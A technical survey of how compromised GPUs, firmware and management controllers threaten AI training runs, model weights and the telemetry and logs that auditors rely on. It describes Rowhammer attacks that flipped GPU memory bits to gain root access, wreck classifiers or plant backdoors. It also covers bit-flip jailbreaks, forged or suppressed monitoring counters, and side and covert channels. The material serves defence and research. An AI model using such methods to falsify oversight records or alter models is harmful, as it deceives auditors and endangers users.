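# Compromised AI chips and firmware: the threat to training, model weights and monitoring logs

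## The parts of an AI server and what oversight takes on trust from them

Compromised computing hardware has circuits, built-in software or settings that someone has altered to make it do something its owner did not intend. In artificial intelligence, the concern is with the specialised chips, servers and networks used to train and run large models. Companies that develop these models record what they trained, which jobs they ran and what their models did. Auditors, regulators and the companies' own safety staff rely on those records, most of which are produced by the same machines that do the work. Someone who controls those machines at a low enough level might therefore change the result of a training run, copy the finished model or falsify the records of either, and leave little trace in the software that people normally inspect.

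### Inside the server

According to NVIDIA's parts list, the DGX B300 server has eight graphics processing units (GPUs), each with 288 gigabytes of its own memory, and two switch chips that connect them. Two Intel processors run the operating system. The server also has ten network devices and a small management computer with its own network port. Many of these parts contain processors that run their own code.

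The GPUs do the arithmetic. Chips built for this work, including GPUs and Google's TPUs, are called accelerators. During training, an accelerator's memory holds the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model. Code and data must sit unencrypted in that memory while the chip works on them, as *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) points out in its study of the security design of NVIDIA's H100.

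A program called the driver, which runs on the main processors, sends work to the accelerator and reads its state. Smaller control processors inside the accelerator manage the chip and run firmware, which NIST, the US standards agency, defines as software that gives low-level control of a device's hardware and stays in place when the power goes off. The H100's system processor is a partial exception, since its firmware arrives as files with the driver and loads at start-up. According to NVIDIA's *GSP Firmware*, this processor takes over initialisation and management tasks from the driver. Its code is closed, and NVIDIA does not publish what most of the chip's control registers do. Gu and colleagues had to infer the control processors' roles from patents and from messages between the driver and the chip, and even a laboratory that owns thousands of these accelerators has little more information.

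The main processors run the training program and the driver. Before either can start, boot firmware sets up the machine and loads the operating system, which can examine the boot firmware only after that firmware has run. Gu and colleagues report that when a GPU is in its ordinary mode, an administrator of the operating system can freely read and change the GPU's control registers and memory.

The management computer is the baseboard management controller (BMC). CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, describes it as a trusted component that works separately from the operating system and allows remote control of a server even when the server is shut down. On the B300, it stays available when too few power supplies are working for the server to boot. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* explains that administrators use the BMC to change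 boot settings, install firmware and read temperature, power draw and fan speed. It also warns that BMCs often run third-party firmware outside the usual security monitoring. A virus scanner on the main processors cannot inspect the BMC, because the BMC does not run under the same operating system. The NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, warns that attackers can use BMC firmware to control a server while bypassing traditional security tools.

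Interconnects carry data between chips and between servers. PCIe joins the main processors to the GPUs, NVLink joins GPUs to one another, and InfiniBand or Ethernet joins the servers. In the B300, eight network cards connect directly to the GPUs, so training traffic between servers need not pass through the main processors, where monitoring software runs. Two other network devices carry storage and management traffic. NVIDIA's *Core Components* describes a similar division for the earlier B200, with a separate port for the BMC. A network card or switch with altered firmware could in principle read or change any unencrypted data that crosses it. Some of these links can be encrypted. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a confidential computing mode that encrypts both the PCIe link and the NVLink connections. Confidential computing runs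 work inside a protected part of the processor, called a trusted execution environment, so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter it.

At every level, software learns about the component beneath it by reading values that the component supplies. If someone has replaced a device's firmware, the replacement supplies the version number that the driver reads, so that number may be false.

### The records and what they rest on

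Five kinds of record matter most to oversight. Each depends on a different set of parts.

| Record | What it contains | What its truth rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Training log | Settings, data used, and the model's error at each step | Training program, operating system, storage, and the accelerators that computed the error |
| Checkpoint | The weights as saved at some point in training | Accelerator arithmetic and memory, interconnects, storage |
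| Inference or agent transcript | Inputs to a trained model, its outputs, and any actions it took through other software | The software that runs the model, operating system, network, storage |
| Telemetry | The machine's readings of its own power, temperature, memory use and errors | Sensors, accelerator firmware, driver and monitoring program; the BMC for server-wide readings |
| Attestation report | A chip's signed statement of its identity and the firmware and software it has loaded | The chip's secret key and start-up code, and the maker's list of expected values |

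Unlike the other records, a checkpoint is the model itself, so anyone who holds a copy can load it and test it. But it cannot show how the weights came to have their values. Even if every line of the training log is accurate, the weights may contain a change too small to move the average error. A match between the training log and a telemetry file adds little if both passed through the same operating system, because the two are independent evidence only to the extent that different components produced them.

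### Three harms and four kinds of access

Training is corrupted when someone makes the hardware change data, arithmetic or weights, so that the resulting model is worse or behaves differently than its developers believe. Weights are stolen when someone who should not have the model gets a usable copy of it. Logs are false when they do not match what happened, including when entries are missing.

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, treat both theft and sabotage as aims of a hostile state, which might want an advanced model for itself or to stop a rival from having one. SL5 stands for Security Level 5, a term from the US research organisation RAND for protection that could plausibly withstand the most capable states' top-priority operations. The draft describes such an operation as comparable to 1,000 skilled people working for years with up to $1 billion.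 Smith and Ingram of Sandia National Laboratories (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, list hardware as one of five areas open to attack in AI systems and cite research on malicious circuits that could corrupt a model or extract information from it.

Stealing model weights requires moving a large amount of data out, so the SL5 draft calls for a physical cap on outbound bandwidth around the machines that hold them. The cap doesn't stop an attacker from corrupting a training run or falsifying a log, because neither requires data to leave the building. RAND's 2024 study of the security of model weights concentrates on theft, and its list of 38 attack routes omits some methods, such as poisoning training data, that serve mainly to damage a model. But it does call for hardware-level protection of monitoring logs from Security Level 4 upwards.

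What an attacker can do depends heavily on where the attacker stands:

- An ordinary user of a shared machine can run programs on it but does not control the operating system. A cloud customer who rents part of a GPU is in this position.
- An administrator can replace the driver, install firmware and use the BMC. An intruder who steals an administrator's password gains the same powers.
- A person with physical access can open the server, attach a device to a link or swap a part.
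- A supplier designs, makes, assembles or ships the equipment, or writes its firmware, and can act before the buyer ever switches the machine on, or later through an update.

The same attacker may hold more than one of these positions. An intelligence agency could rent time on a cloud server like any other customer while also cultivating an employee of a parts supplier.

A defence against one kind of access may be worthless against another. Confidential computing on NVIDIA's GPUs is designed mainly to protect against the administrator. Gu and colleagues read its design as also covering someone who intercepts traffic on the PCIe link or pulls a GPU out of its slot, but not someone who opens the chip's package to probe the memory. Thiergart and colleagues write simply that commercial designs do not cover physical attacks. On either reading, users must still trust the supplier, because NVIDIA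 signs the firmware and vouches for the chip.

### How a machine checks its own firmware

The root of trust is the hardware component that starts a chain of checks and must itself be assumed to work correctly, because nothing checks it. For the H100, NVIDIA burns a unique secret key into each chip during manufacture and stores the earliest start-up code in memory that no update can change. Some systems add an external controller, made by Microchip, that also verifies the first firmware to load. One server needs several roots of trust, since a sound root in a disk controller, for example, is no evidence that the GPU is sound. TechTarget's *How can platform firmware be protected from attacks* notes that a hard disk controller has its own processor and firmware and may need a chain of trust separate from the host's.

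Signed firmware builds on that root. The maker signs code with a private key, and the device will not run code whose signature does not match. According to Electronic Design's *Secure Tomorrow's Data Centers with Platform Firmware Resiliency*, the root verifies the first firmware component, and verification then moves up to the operating system one component at a time. The main processors usually use Secure Boot, which enforces a policy based on certificates and code digests that system and operating-system vendors place in the machine. NSA's *Guidance for Managing UEFI Secure Boot* (2025) urges owners to check that the configuration is right. A valid signature shows who approved the code and that nobody has changed it since, but it does not guarantee the code's quality. Eclypsium, a company that sells firmware security tools, notes that signed boot software may contain known flaws that let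 attackers bypass Secure Boot, and that the list for blocking such software typically does not update automatically. A signature offers no protection against a dishonest supplier, because the supplier holds the key.

Measured boot records what code a machine loads but doesn't block any of it. *Introduction to the Secure Boot Chain* explains that the machine stores a digest of the next component (a short number that changes if the code changes) in a trusted location, so that it can be checked later. That location is commonly a small security chip called a Trusted Platform Module. Each of the chip's registers summarises one area, such as firmware code or firmware settings, according to NSA's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024). In attestation, the chip signs its measurements so that someone elsewhere can compare them with the values the maker published. The measurements show what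 the machine loaded, but not everything it did afterwards. They also cover only one device at a time, and IETF's *Composite Platform Attestation* (2026), a working draft from the body that sets internet standards, calls today's platform attestation "disaggregated".

### One record, from chip to auditor

Suppose an auditor is told "this job ran on these 1,000 chips for six hours". At eight GPUs per server, that claim covers 125 servers. If they are B300 servers, they contain 250 main processors, 250 GPU switch chips, 1,250 network devices and 125 BMCs.

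The record begins in the GPUs. Sensors and counters measure power, memory use and activity, and the chip's firmware reports the readings along with the chip's identity. If the circuits or the firmware produce a false reading, later steps will pass it on even if they work correctly.

On each server, the administrator controls both the driver and the monitoring program that receives its readings, often NVIDIA's Data Center GPU Manager. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) states that a privileged host can reset, forge or suppress the counters on current GPUs, and that even the H100 has no built-in sealed log. An auditor who relies on these readings is therefore trusting the administrator and anyone who has taken over the administrator's account.

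The word "job" comes from the scheduler, a program that assigns machines to users. NVIDIA has described how to combine its monitoring program with Slurm, a common scheduler. When a job starts, a script on the server starts the monitoring program recording under the job's number, and another script stops the recording when the job ends. "Six hours" is therefore the time between those two commands. NVIDIA cautions that any gap between the commands and the actual work is included in the figures. The record is accurate only if the scheduler, the scripts and the server's clock are all right, and a job number does not show what the program was computing.

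Next the script writes a report file. In NVIDIA's example, it runs under the job owner's account and saves the file in the job's working directory, where the person being audited could ordinarily edit it. NVIDIA mentions a system directory as an alternative, which shifts the trust back to the administrator. The sample report, from April 2019, covers eight GPUs over 2,938.68 seconds and gives their energy use as 4,088,486 joules. Dividing the energy by the time gives about 1,391 watts, close to the 1,381 watts that the report lists as average power. An auditor could catch a careless edit with this arithmetic, but not a false reading at the source that had affected both the energy and power figures.

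NVIDIA's newer Fleet Intelligence service uses a program on each server to stream telemetry to NVIDIA's cloud, so the operator no longer holds the only copy. However, the program still runs on the operator's machine, and NVIDIA's customer chooses whether to install it. The service also performs attestation on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, daily or on demand. A pass means that a GPU's measurements matched NVIDIA's published values at the time of the check. It does not show which jobs the GPU ran, and relying on it requires trusting NVIDIA's verification service as well.

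The last stage is storage, which lasts until the auditor opens the record. A tamper-evident log is designed to reveal changes or deletions made after an entry arrives, but it cannot correct an entry that was false on arrival. The auditor also needs an inventory from another source, because an accurate record of 1,000 chips does not show whether there are 1,000 more. An electricity meter outside the servers would help a little. At their rated 14.5 kilowatts each, 125 B300 servers would use nearly 11 megawatt-hours in six hours, so a much lower reading would count against a claim that they had run at full load. A reading in the expected range would not show which heavy job they had run.

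### What different kinds of evidence can establish

Public evidence about tampering with these parts comes mostly from laboratory attacks and reports of real break-ins. Researchers who alter or copy a model in a laboratory show that it is possible on the equipment they had, with the access they gave themselves. A report of a real break-in shows that one happened at least once. Neither kind of evidence shows how often tampering happens, because researchers choose targets they expect to be vulnerable, and nobody knows how many servers attackers have entered unnoticed or how many servers anyone has examined closely enough to tell.

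RAND warns that most advanced intrusions last for years before discovery, and many of the national security experts it consulted knew of state attacks, most of which had never become public. A short list of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that hardware tampering is rare, though this secrecy doesn't show that it is common. RAND used expert judgement to score how feasible each route of attack was. The experts largely agreed about ordinary digital break-ins, but their answers varied widely on physical access and supply chains, the two routes that matter most for hardware tampering.

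## Laboratory experiments that altered a model through GPU memory

Between July 2025 and August 2026, researchers published five attacks in which a program with no special rights changed data in a GPU's memory that it had no permission to write. The operating system and the driver are supposed to keep each user's programs out of other users' memory, which leaves an ordinary user of a shared machine in the weakest position to tamper with someone else's model. All five attacks use Rowhammer, a flaw by which repeatedly accessing one row of memory cells changes bits in nearby rows.

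### How bits flip and how memory corrects them

A memory chip stores each bit as a small electrical charge in a cell and arranges the cells in rows. To read any bit, the chip has to activate the whole row, which makes a little charge leak in the rows beside it. The chip makes up for ordinary leakage by refreshing every row many times a second. But if a program activates one row often enough between refreshes, the charge in a neighboring cell can change so much that the chip reads a 0 as a 1, or the reverse. The program accesses only its own memory, so the rules that separate users don't stop it.

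Memory makers responded with a defence inside the chip that looks for heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early. It can track only a limited number of rows, and researchers have bypassed it in several generations of ordinary computer memory.

Error-correcting code (ECC) is a second defence. The memory stores extra check bits with each block of data, and only certain combinations of data and check bits are valid. In the common type of code that corrects one error and detects two, any two valid combinations differ in at least four bits. One wrong bit therefore leaves the block one bit away from the correct combination and at least three from any other, so the hardware can correct it. Two wrong bits leave the block at least two bits away from every valid combination, so the hardware can detect the error but not correct it. Three wrong bits can leave the block one bit away from a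 valid but wrong combination. The hardware then treats this as a single-bit error, changes a fourth bit and passes on the wrong data.

NVIDIA does not disclose which error-correcting code its cards use, but Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, observed all three outcomes on one card and inferred that the code protects data in blocks of 16 bytes. After two wrong bits, the card stops every program running on it and needs a reset. After three, it counts the event as a corrected error, even though the data now has four wrong bits. This is silent data corruption, which chips also produce by accident, but here the telemetry is misleading as well.

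### GPUHammer and the cost of one wrong bit

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) were the first to demonstrate Rowhammer on a separate graphics card. They tested three NVIDIA products with ECC off: the RTX A6000, a workstation card also available in the cloud; a laptop RTX 3080; and the A100, a data-centre accelerator. They tested four banks (sections of a memory chip) on each product, for about 30 hours per bank. They found eight bit flips on the A6000 and none on the other two.

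Because of how computers store weights, eight wrong bits out of billions can matter a great deal in a model, though they would matter little in most data. A common 16-bit format uses five bits for an exponent, which sets the size of the number, and ten for its digits. Changing the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. A number that large can outweigh everything else the model computes.

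The team tried four of the flips on five image classifiers. Two of them hit the highest exponent bit and reduced every model's accuracy to 0.12% or less. ResNet50, the most accurate of the five, fell from 80.26% to 0.08% with one flip and to 0.02% with the other. The test images come from 1,000 categories, so guessing would score about 0.1%. The other two flips changed mantissa bits and made almost no difference. Each accuracy reported after a flip is the lowest from 50 attempts, which took about half an hour per model. With one of the damaging flips, eight attempts were enough on average to cut a model's accuracy by more than 99%.

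The attack worked only if the attacker and the victim took turns on the same GPU and the victim's software used a memory manager whose behaviour the attacker could predict. The attacker didn't need administrator rights. ECC would have corrected all eight flips, since no two fell in the same row. It takes up about 6.5% of the card's memory and slowed the machine-learning programs the team measured by 3% to 10%, which helps explain why some owners leave it off. Lin and colleagues add that dividing the GPU's memory between customers by hardware channel, or giving one customer the whole GPU under confidential computing, would keep the attacker's data out of the victim's memory banks.

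This is crude sabotage, because a classifier that gets nearly everything wrong will draw complaints within minutes, and its operator can restore it by reloading the weights. The experiment provides little evidence about whether an attacker could make a change that nobody notices.

### From one flipped bit to control of the machine

Three attacks that became public in early April 2026 targeted GPU page tables, which are more useful to an attacker than a model weight. Page tables list the parts of memory that each program is allowed to access, and the GPU stores them in the same memory as everything else. If a bit flip changes an entry in the attacker's own page table, the attacker's program may gain access to other users' memory or to the page tables themselves.

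GDDRHammer, by Hu, Brown and colleagues, covered the most hardware. According to *GPU Memory Exploits*, a website about this attack and GeForge, the team examined 25 GPUs with GDDR6 memory, the type found in many workstation and desktop cards. It obtained on average about 64 times as many bit flips as earlier work. An ordinary user's program could then read and write all of the host computer's main memory. The attack needed the host's input–output memory management unit (IOMMU), which limits the parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can reach, to be off. Schneier (2026), in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, notes that machines commonly ship with it disabled.

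Wan, Guo and colleagues, in *GeForge*, reached the same result by corrupting a different level of the page tables, again with the IOMMU off. Their main target was the RTX 3060, a popular desktop card, on which the attack gained root access, meaning full control of the host's operating system. The GeForge team counted 1,171 flips on that card, though some secondary accounts credit the other team with the number. The GeForge team reports "over 1,100" in its own slides, and Schneier attributes the exact figure to them, along with 202 flips on a workstation card.

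In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran an ordinary user's program on an A6000 with ECC disabled. Once they controlled the page tables, they corrupted data that NVIDIA's driver trusted and exploited bugs in the driver to gain root access. The attack worked even with the IOMMU on, because an IOMMU has to let the GPU reach the driver's own buffers.

The same experiment did more to models than GPUHammer had. The team read a large language model's weights from GPU memory and took secret keys from an NVIDIA cryptography library. They also reduced the accuracy of image classifiers from as much as 80% to zero by changing one branch instruction in the library that performs the models' arithmetic. The weights were unchanged, so comparing those in memory with the original file would not reveal the tampering.

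ECC stopped all three attacks in their published form, but many machines run without it. Lin and colleagues found two cloud providers that rented out A6000 and A4000 cards with ECC off by default. According to The Hacker News, the GPUBreach team knew of no defence for desktop and laptop cards, where ECC was not available.

### GPUThor and the limits of error correction

In August 2026, the Toronto group behind GPUHammer and GPUBreach disclosed GPUThor, which can defeat ECC. Lin and colleagues tested four NVIDIA Ampere workstation cards with GDDR6 memory, spending 24 hours on each of four banks per card. With ECC off, the counts ranged from 72,000 bit flips per gigabyte on the RTX A4000 to 377,000 on the RTX A5000. On the A6000, GPUThor produced 114,000 flips per gigabyte, compared with 16 for GPUHammer. Taking over an A6000 without ECC took about a minute with GPUThor, compared with about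 22 hours with GPUHammer's method, nearly all of it spent looking for a suitable flip.

When bit flips are this dense, some fall into the same block, which defeats ECC. In the tests without ECC, the team found 387 cases of two wrong bits in one 16-byte block and two cases of three wrong bits. The A5000 accounted for 306 of the double errors and both of the triple errors.

The team could turn ECC on only for the A6000, which it owned, because the cloud provider that supplied the other three cards did not allow it. The team therefore could not test the most vulnerable card with ECC on. Across four banks, the A6000 had 94 errors that ECC detected but could not correct, and one silent corruption. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) gives 11 detected errors and one silent corruption in a day, but those figures are for a single bank.

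Lin and colleagues used a single silent corruption on one card to gain root access with both ECC and the IOMMU on. One such error is far too little evidence to estimate how common they would be on other cards. Some of the detected errors could also be exploited, because the card kept running for about ten milliseconds after detecting one, and programs could use the bad data in that time. Of the 94 detected errors, 26 were suitable, though this version of the attack needed the IOMMU off. Preparation took about four days and the attack itself less than two minutes.

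An attacker who only wants to disrupt work has an easier task. With ECC on, the A6000 had about one detected error an hour, and each one stopped everything running on the card. Assuming a typical recovery time for cloud servers, the team calculated that the machine would be unavailable 22.7% of the time. The A100 and later data-centre GPUs can confine such an error to the program that caused it.

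With ECC on, the team caused crashes and took control of the machine. It did not alter a model, but it gained the same kind of access to GPU memory that GPUBreach had used to alter one, so there is little reason to think ECC would have protected a model.

| Attack | Cards on which bits flipped | Protections that were off | Furthest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | RTX A6000 | ECC | Image classifiers reduced to guessing |
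| GDDRHammer (2026) | GDDR6 cards, including RTX A6000 | ECC, IOMMU | Access to all of the host's memory |
| GeForge (2026) | RTX 3060, RTX A6000 | ECC, IOMMU | Root access |
| GPUBreach (2026) | RTX A6000 | ECC | Root access, stolen weights, altered program code |
| GPUThor (2026) | RTX A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | None in its strongest form, on the A6000 | Root access |

### What NVIDIA advises

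After GPUHammer, NVIDIA published a notice in July 2025 recommending that users turn on ECC, noting that the researchers' own tests had shown it stopped the attack. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* calls this advice correct for the attacks that existed at the time.

NVIDIA issued new guidance in August 2026. OSG (2026), whose members share computers for scientific research, summarised it for its administrators. NVIDIA still recommends ECC, but now as one layer of defence among several. It also advises owners to enable the IOMMU and confirm that it works, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, review which users share a GPU, and choose data-centre products where they need higher assurance. OSG warns its members that ECC is not a complete defence and that a driver update alone will not fix a hardware problem.

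NVIDIA says that a properly configured IOMMU can block or substantially limit the demonstrated route to the host, while GPUThor reports reaching the host with the IOMMU on. Both can be true if the IOMMU only limits the attack. It stops the simpler route, but the harder one depends on bugs in NVIDIA's driver. NVIDIA could protect the host by fixing those bugs, but other users' data in the GPU's own memory would remain exposed.

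Watching error counts is sound advice because an attacker will usually cause many corrected errors before finding a useful one. But Lin and colleagues found that the counter for corrected errors becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors and then mostly stops rising. Silent corruption also doesn't appear in the card's separate record of retired memory rows. Operators who read the counters often should notice an attack in progress, but it may not be apparent to an auditor who sees only the final total.

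### Data-centre chips with stacked memory

The A100, the H100 and their successors use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks memory chips in layers, instead of GDDR6. None of these experiments has flipped a bit in HBM. GPUHammer found no flips on an A100. GPUThor found none on an A30, an HBM card from the same generation, or on several newer cards with GDDR memory. Its search of these cards was far from exhaustive, covering one gigabyte of memory on each.

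HBM may still be vulnerable to Rowhammer. Lin and colleagues cite earlier work that flipped bits in HBM2 chips, though with special test equipment instead of a program on a GPU. The absence of flips on the A100 and A30 may therefore come from a better defence inside the chip or from an attack that did not suit it. In *GPUBreach*, Lin and colleagues interpret NVIDIA's Rowhammer notice as suggesting that Ampere, Ada, Hopper and Blackwell cards may all be affected.

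The A100 and later HBM accelerators also have ECC inside the memory chip. TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack* reports that Hopper and Blackwell cards with this feature turn it on automatically, so owners cannot leave it off by mistake. It corrects single errors before they are visible outside the chip. This protects the data, but it also weakens a finding of no flips, because a researcher cannot distinguish memory that never flips from memory whose flips were corrected. This kind of code can fail in the same way as the code on the A6000 if one block has enough wrong bits.

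No public Rowhammer attack works on H100s or newer chips. This should reassure a laboratory that trains on them about what an ordinary criminal could do today, but much less about what a state agency could do, since a few university researchers raised the published flip rate on the A6000 about 7,000-fold in little more than a year.

### Planting a hidden behaviour

A saboteur would often prefer to plant a backdoor, which leaves a model working normally except when its input contains a chosen signal, such as a small pattern in an image. Researchers have studied for years how few bits of a finished model an attacker must change to plant one. *TBT* (2019) proposed flipping several bits in a computer's main memory. In *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021), Tol, Islam and colleagues objected that such work relied on simulated bit flips that real memory chips often would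 not permit. They designed their changes around the limits of the hardware and were the first to plant a backdoor in a classifier using Rowhammer on an actual machine.

OneFlip, which Li, Meng and colleagues presented in 2025 in "One Bit Flip Is Sufficient for Backdooring DNNs", reduced the number of bit flips needed to backdoor a deep neural network (DNN) to one. A single flip can be enough because changing one exponent bit can change a weight enormously, which is also why a single flip can ruin a classifier. To plant a backdoor instead, the attacker has to choose a weight that matters only when the signal is present. That requires knowing the model's weights, which is easy if anyone can download the model and hard if its developer keeps it secret.

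The attacker also has to be able to flip that particular bit. *ROBBIN* (2026) argues that OneFlip and similar methods unrealistically assume an attacker can flip any bit at any location. By an estimate it cites, only about one in 2,000 memory cells is vulnerable, and the vulnerable cells are in different places on every device. An attacker can try to move the model around in memory until the right weight sits on a vulnerable cell. But the same hammering may flip other cells nearby, and one stray flip in an exponent can wreck the model and expose the attack. GPUThor may be less suited to this purpose than its flip counts suggest, because an attack that causes thousands of flips is harder to confine to one.

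The page-table attacks avoid this problem. Once an attacker has used one bit flip to gain free access to GPU memory, they can write any value to any weight, wherever the weak cells are. GPUBreach reports using that access to destroy accuracy and steal data, not to plant a backdoor. But nothing in the method limits it to these uses, and an attacker who can read the weights first also has the information needed to choose which one to change.

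Most of this work concerns image classifiers, which are small and simple compared with current language models. But *GPUBreach*, by Lin and colleagues, lists jailbreaking a large language model (getting it to answer requests it would normally refuse) among the earlier results of Rowhammer attacks on GPUs. *PrisonBreak* (2025), by Coalson, Woo and colleagues, reports that a jailbreak needs 25 or fewer targeted bit flips. A very small change to a model's weights can evidently undo its safety training, although removing refusals is a cruder change than making the model hold a chosen opinion.

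### Changing a model from the layer beneath

Eclypsium, a firmware security company, published a study in October 2026 in which the attacker already controls part of the machine beneath the model and does not need Rowhammer. Garland (2026), in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, says that NVIDIA worked with Eclypsium on the demonstration and that traditional security tools did not detect the compromise. Changes to a running model's weights altered its geopolitical forecast in one case and its advice to a patient with chest pain in another.

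These results are more worrying than a classifier that fails on everything, because a wrong forecast or wrong medical advice can look like an ordinary answer. However, two altered answers do not show how reliably an attacker could choose what a model will say, or how much the change would affect its other answers. Some of the study's warnings go further than its demonstration. Geller (2026), in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure*, quotes one that a subtle change could lead a model that writes software to weaken security checks or choose unsafe components. That is a plausible extension of the result, but the study did not demonstrate it.

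The study assumes an attacker with high privileges. Geller reports that the easiest target is the host machine, including its operating system, kernel (the operating system's core) and graphics drivers, and that an attacker could also get in through firmware, memory controllers or management processors. Someone who controls the host has at least an administrator's powers. It is unsurprising that such a person can change a model, since a GPU in its ordinary mode leaves its memory open to the administrator, but the study adds evidence that the change can be meaningful. These privileges are also easier to get than they sound, because GPUBreach and GPUThor each turned an ordinary user into an administrator, and flaws in BMC firmware can do the same for an intruder on the network.

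NVIDIA replied that memory protections block this route. Its reply and the demonstration could both be true if those protections were missing or switched off on the machine Eclypsium used. Stopping an attacker who controls the operating system would need protections beyond the GPU's ordinary mode, so the reply reassures only customers who have turned them on.

Eclypsium sells products for securing AI infrastructure and advertises them alongside the research on its website, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. NVIDIA's involvement makes the technical result less likely to be wrong, since the company had no obvious reason to help exaggerate a weakness in its own platform, but the two examples may still be unrepresentative.

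### The distance to a training run

All of these experiments changed a trained model while it was in use. Serving a model does not update its weights, so an altered bit keeps its effect until someone reloads the file. The file on disk is unchanged, and a check at startup would have passed because the change came later. An overseer therefore cannot establish how the running copy behaves by testing a stored one.

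Training is a harder target because the training program updates the weights at every step, often hundreds of thousands of times in a run. If a flip made one weight enormous, the model's error would probably jump and engineers would go back to an earlier checkpoint. If the change were small, later updates might erase it. To make a chosen behaviour survive, an attacker would have to predict how the rest of training would affect the change, or return and make it again. The Rowhammer attacks face two further obstacles, since frontier developers train on HBM accelerators and have little reason to let strangers run programs on them during a run. An attacker who controls the host avoids both obstacles but still has to make the change last.

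In public experiments so far, people have degraded, stolen and in a few cases steered models that were already trained. None of these experiments shows anyone steering a frontier training run, but that doesn't prove it is impossible. An attacker with lasting control of the hardware could interfere at many training steps, or could alter the final checkpoint as the machine writes it to storage, which would not require predicting the effects of later training.

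## Laboratory experiments that read models from links, shared memory and physical signals

The GPUBreach team read a language model's weights by first breaking the protections that keep programs out of each other's memory. Other researchers have tried to learn about models by observing hardware during normal operation. They have recorded traffic on the PCIe link, read data that an earlier program left behind, timed delays on shared parts, watched encrypted memory change and measured the radio waves that chips give off. Indirect sources of information, such as delays and radio signals, are called side channels.

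Observing links, shared memory and physical signals can reveal a model's structure (the number, type and size of its layers), its input and output text, or its weights. To get a working model, a thief needs all the weights or a good substitute for them. Only one of the experiments below recovered a complete set of weights, and its largest model had 15 million weights. Most of the best-known experiments date from before 2025 and used hardware that frontier developers do not train on.

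### Traffic on the PCIe link

When a server loads a model into a GPU, the weights cross the PCIe link. In *Hermes Attack*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) placed a commercial recording device on that link. The attacker they had in mind was a customer who buys a company's model inside a protected machine and can open the case. They recorded the traffic while each of three image classifiers processed a single picture, and rebuilt every classifier within 17 minutes on each of three consumer NVIDIA cards. The models had between 274,442 and 15 million weights, and the copies were exactly as accurate as the originals.

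A larger classifier, about 500 megabytes, produced slightly more traffic than the recorder could hold. Zhu and colleagues treated this as a limit of their equipment, since recorders with more memory existed. That seems right, because a model's size gives little protection when the link carries its weights at full speed. PCIe in a current server moves tens of gigabytes per second, so a terabyte would cross in about a minute.

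The fix is to encrypt the link. Ordinary GPUs could not do this in 2020, but NVIDIA's recent data-centre GPUs can if the owner turns on confidential computing.

### Data left in shared memory

GPUs have a small, fast scratch memory that programs use one after another. *LeftoverLocals* (Sorensen and Khlaaf, 2024) found that on several makes of GPU, an ordinary user's program could read whatever the previous program had left there. On one AMD desktop card, about 181 megabytes leaked for each query to a language model with 7 billion weights, which was enough to reconstruct the model's answers with high accuracy.

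The attack could not steal the model, because even the final layer's weights were too large to capture in full. The attacker had to recognise a public model and use its published weights to work out the model's answer. This method would not have worked on a developer's secret model, because the attacker would have had no copy of the weights.

The flaw affected GPUs from AMD, Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination. NVIDIA confirmed that its GPUs were not affected, possibly because researchers had already found similar leaks in them. By February 2024 Apple, Qualcomm and Imagination had fixed some products, while AMD was still looking into a remedy. Software can also erase its scratch memory before it finishes, but Sorensen and Khlaaf warn that many users would find this difficult because the code they would need to change is often inside libraries. *CloakLM* (2026) proposes disguising the layout of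 GPU memory to make models harder to copy from it.

### Delays on shared links and counters

Two programs that use the same link slow each other down, so an attacker can run one and time its transfers to learn something about the other. *Beyond the Bridge* (2024) reported early results of this kind on NVLink, the connection between GPUs. In *NVBleed* (2025), Zhang, Marquez and colleagues developed the idea on two older data-centre GPUs, the P100 and V100, and also used counters that report traffic on the link. They distinguish their work from *Spy in the GPU-box* (2022), which observed the GPUs' caches (small stores of recently used data) rather than the link.

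The NVBleed team needed no special rights to tell which of 18 applications another user was running, with about 97.8% accuracy. On Google's cloud, they could also often tell which cartoon character a customer in a separate virtual machine was drawing. They recovered no weights. They suggest restricting access to the counters and reducing the precision of the clocks that programs can read. NVIDIA had already released a driver that can restrict the counters, but cloud customers often choose their own driver, so the restriction has to be enforced somewhere customers do not control.

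In an October 2026 experiment, Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (*PAGE404*) studied much newer hardware, NVIDIA's GH200, which joins a main processor to an H100-generation GPU. Its owner can divide the GPU into partitions for different customers, but the team found that the partitions share the counters used to decide when to move data into GPU memory. A program in one partition could identify, with roughly 90% accuracy, which language model was running in another. It could also estimate the length of the text being processed to within about five tokens (word fragments) on average, but again it obtained no weights.

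NVIDIA told the team that it does not consider this a security issue, because the leak is coarse and customers who don't trust each other do not share NVLink. Nazaraliyev and colleagues answer that their attack doesn't require a shared NVLink connection. NVIDIA's case is stronger on model theft, since learning which model is running does not give an attacker the model itself. A laboratory that keeps whole machines to itself also avoids the problem, because no other customer is on the machine to spy on it.

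Both teams also built covert channels, in which two cooperating programs pass data through a route not meant for communication. NVBleed's channel reached 70.59 kilobits per second, and PAGE404's reached about 8.5 kilobits per second. A covert channel can carry weights only if the sending program can already read them.

### Changes in encrypted memory

Some processors encrypt the memory of a trusted execution environment. In AMD's version, SEV, writing the same value to the same memory address always produces the same encrypted result. An administrator who cannot read the values can therefore still tell when one repeats at the same address.

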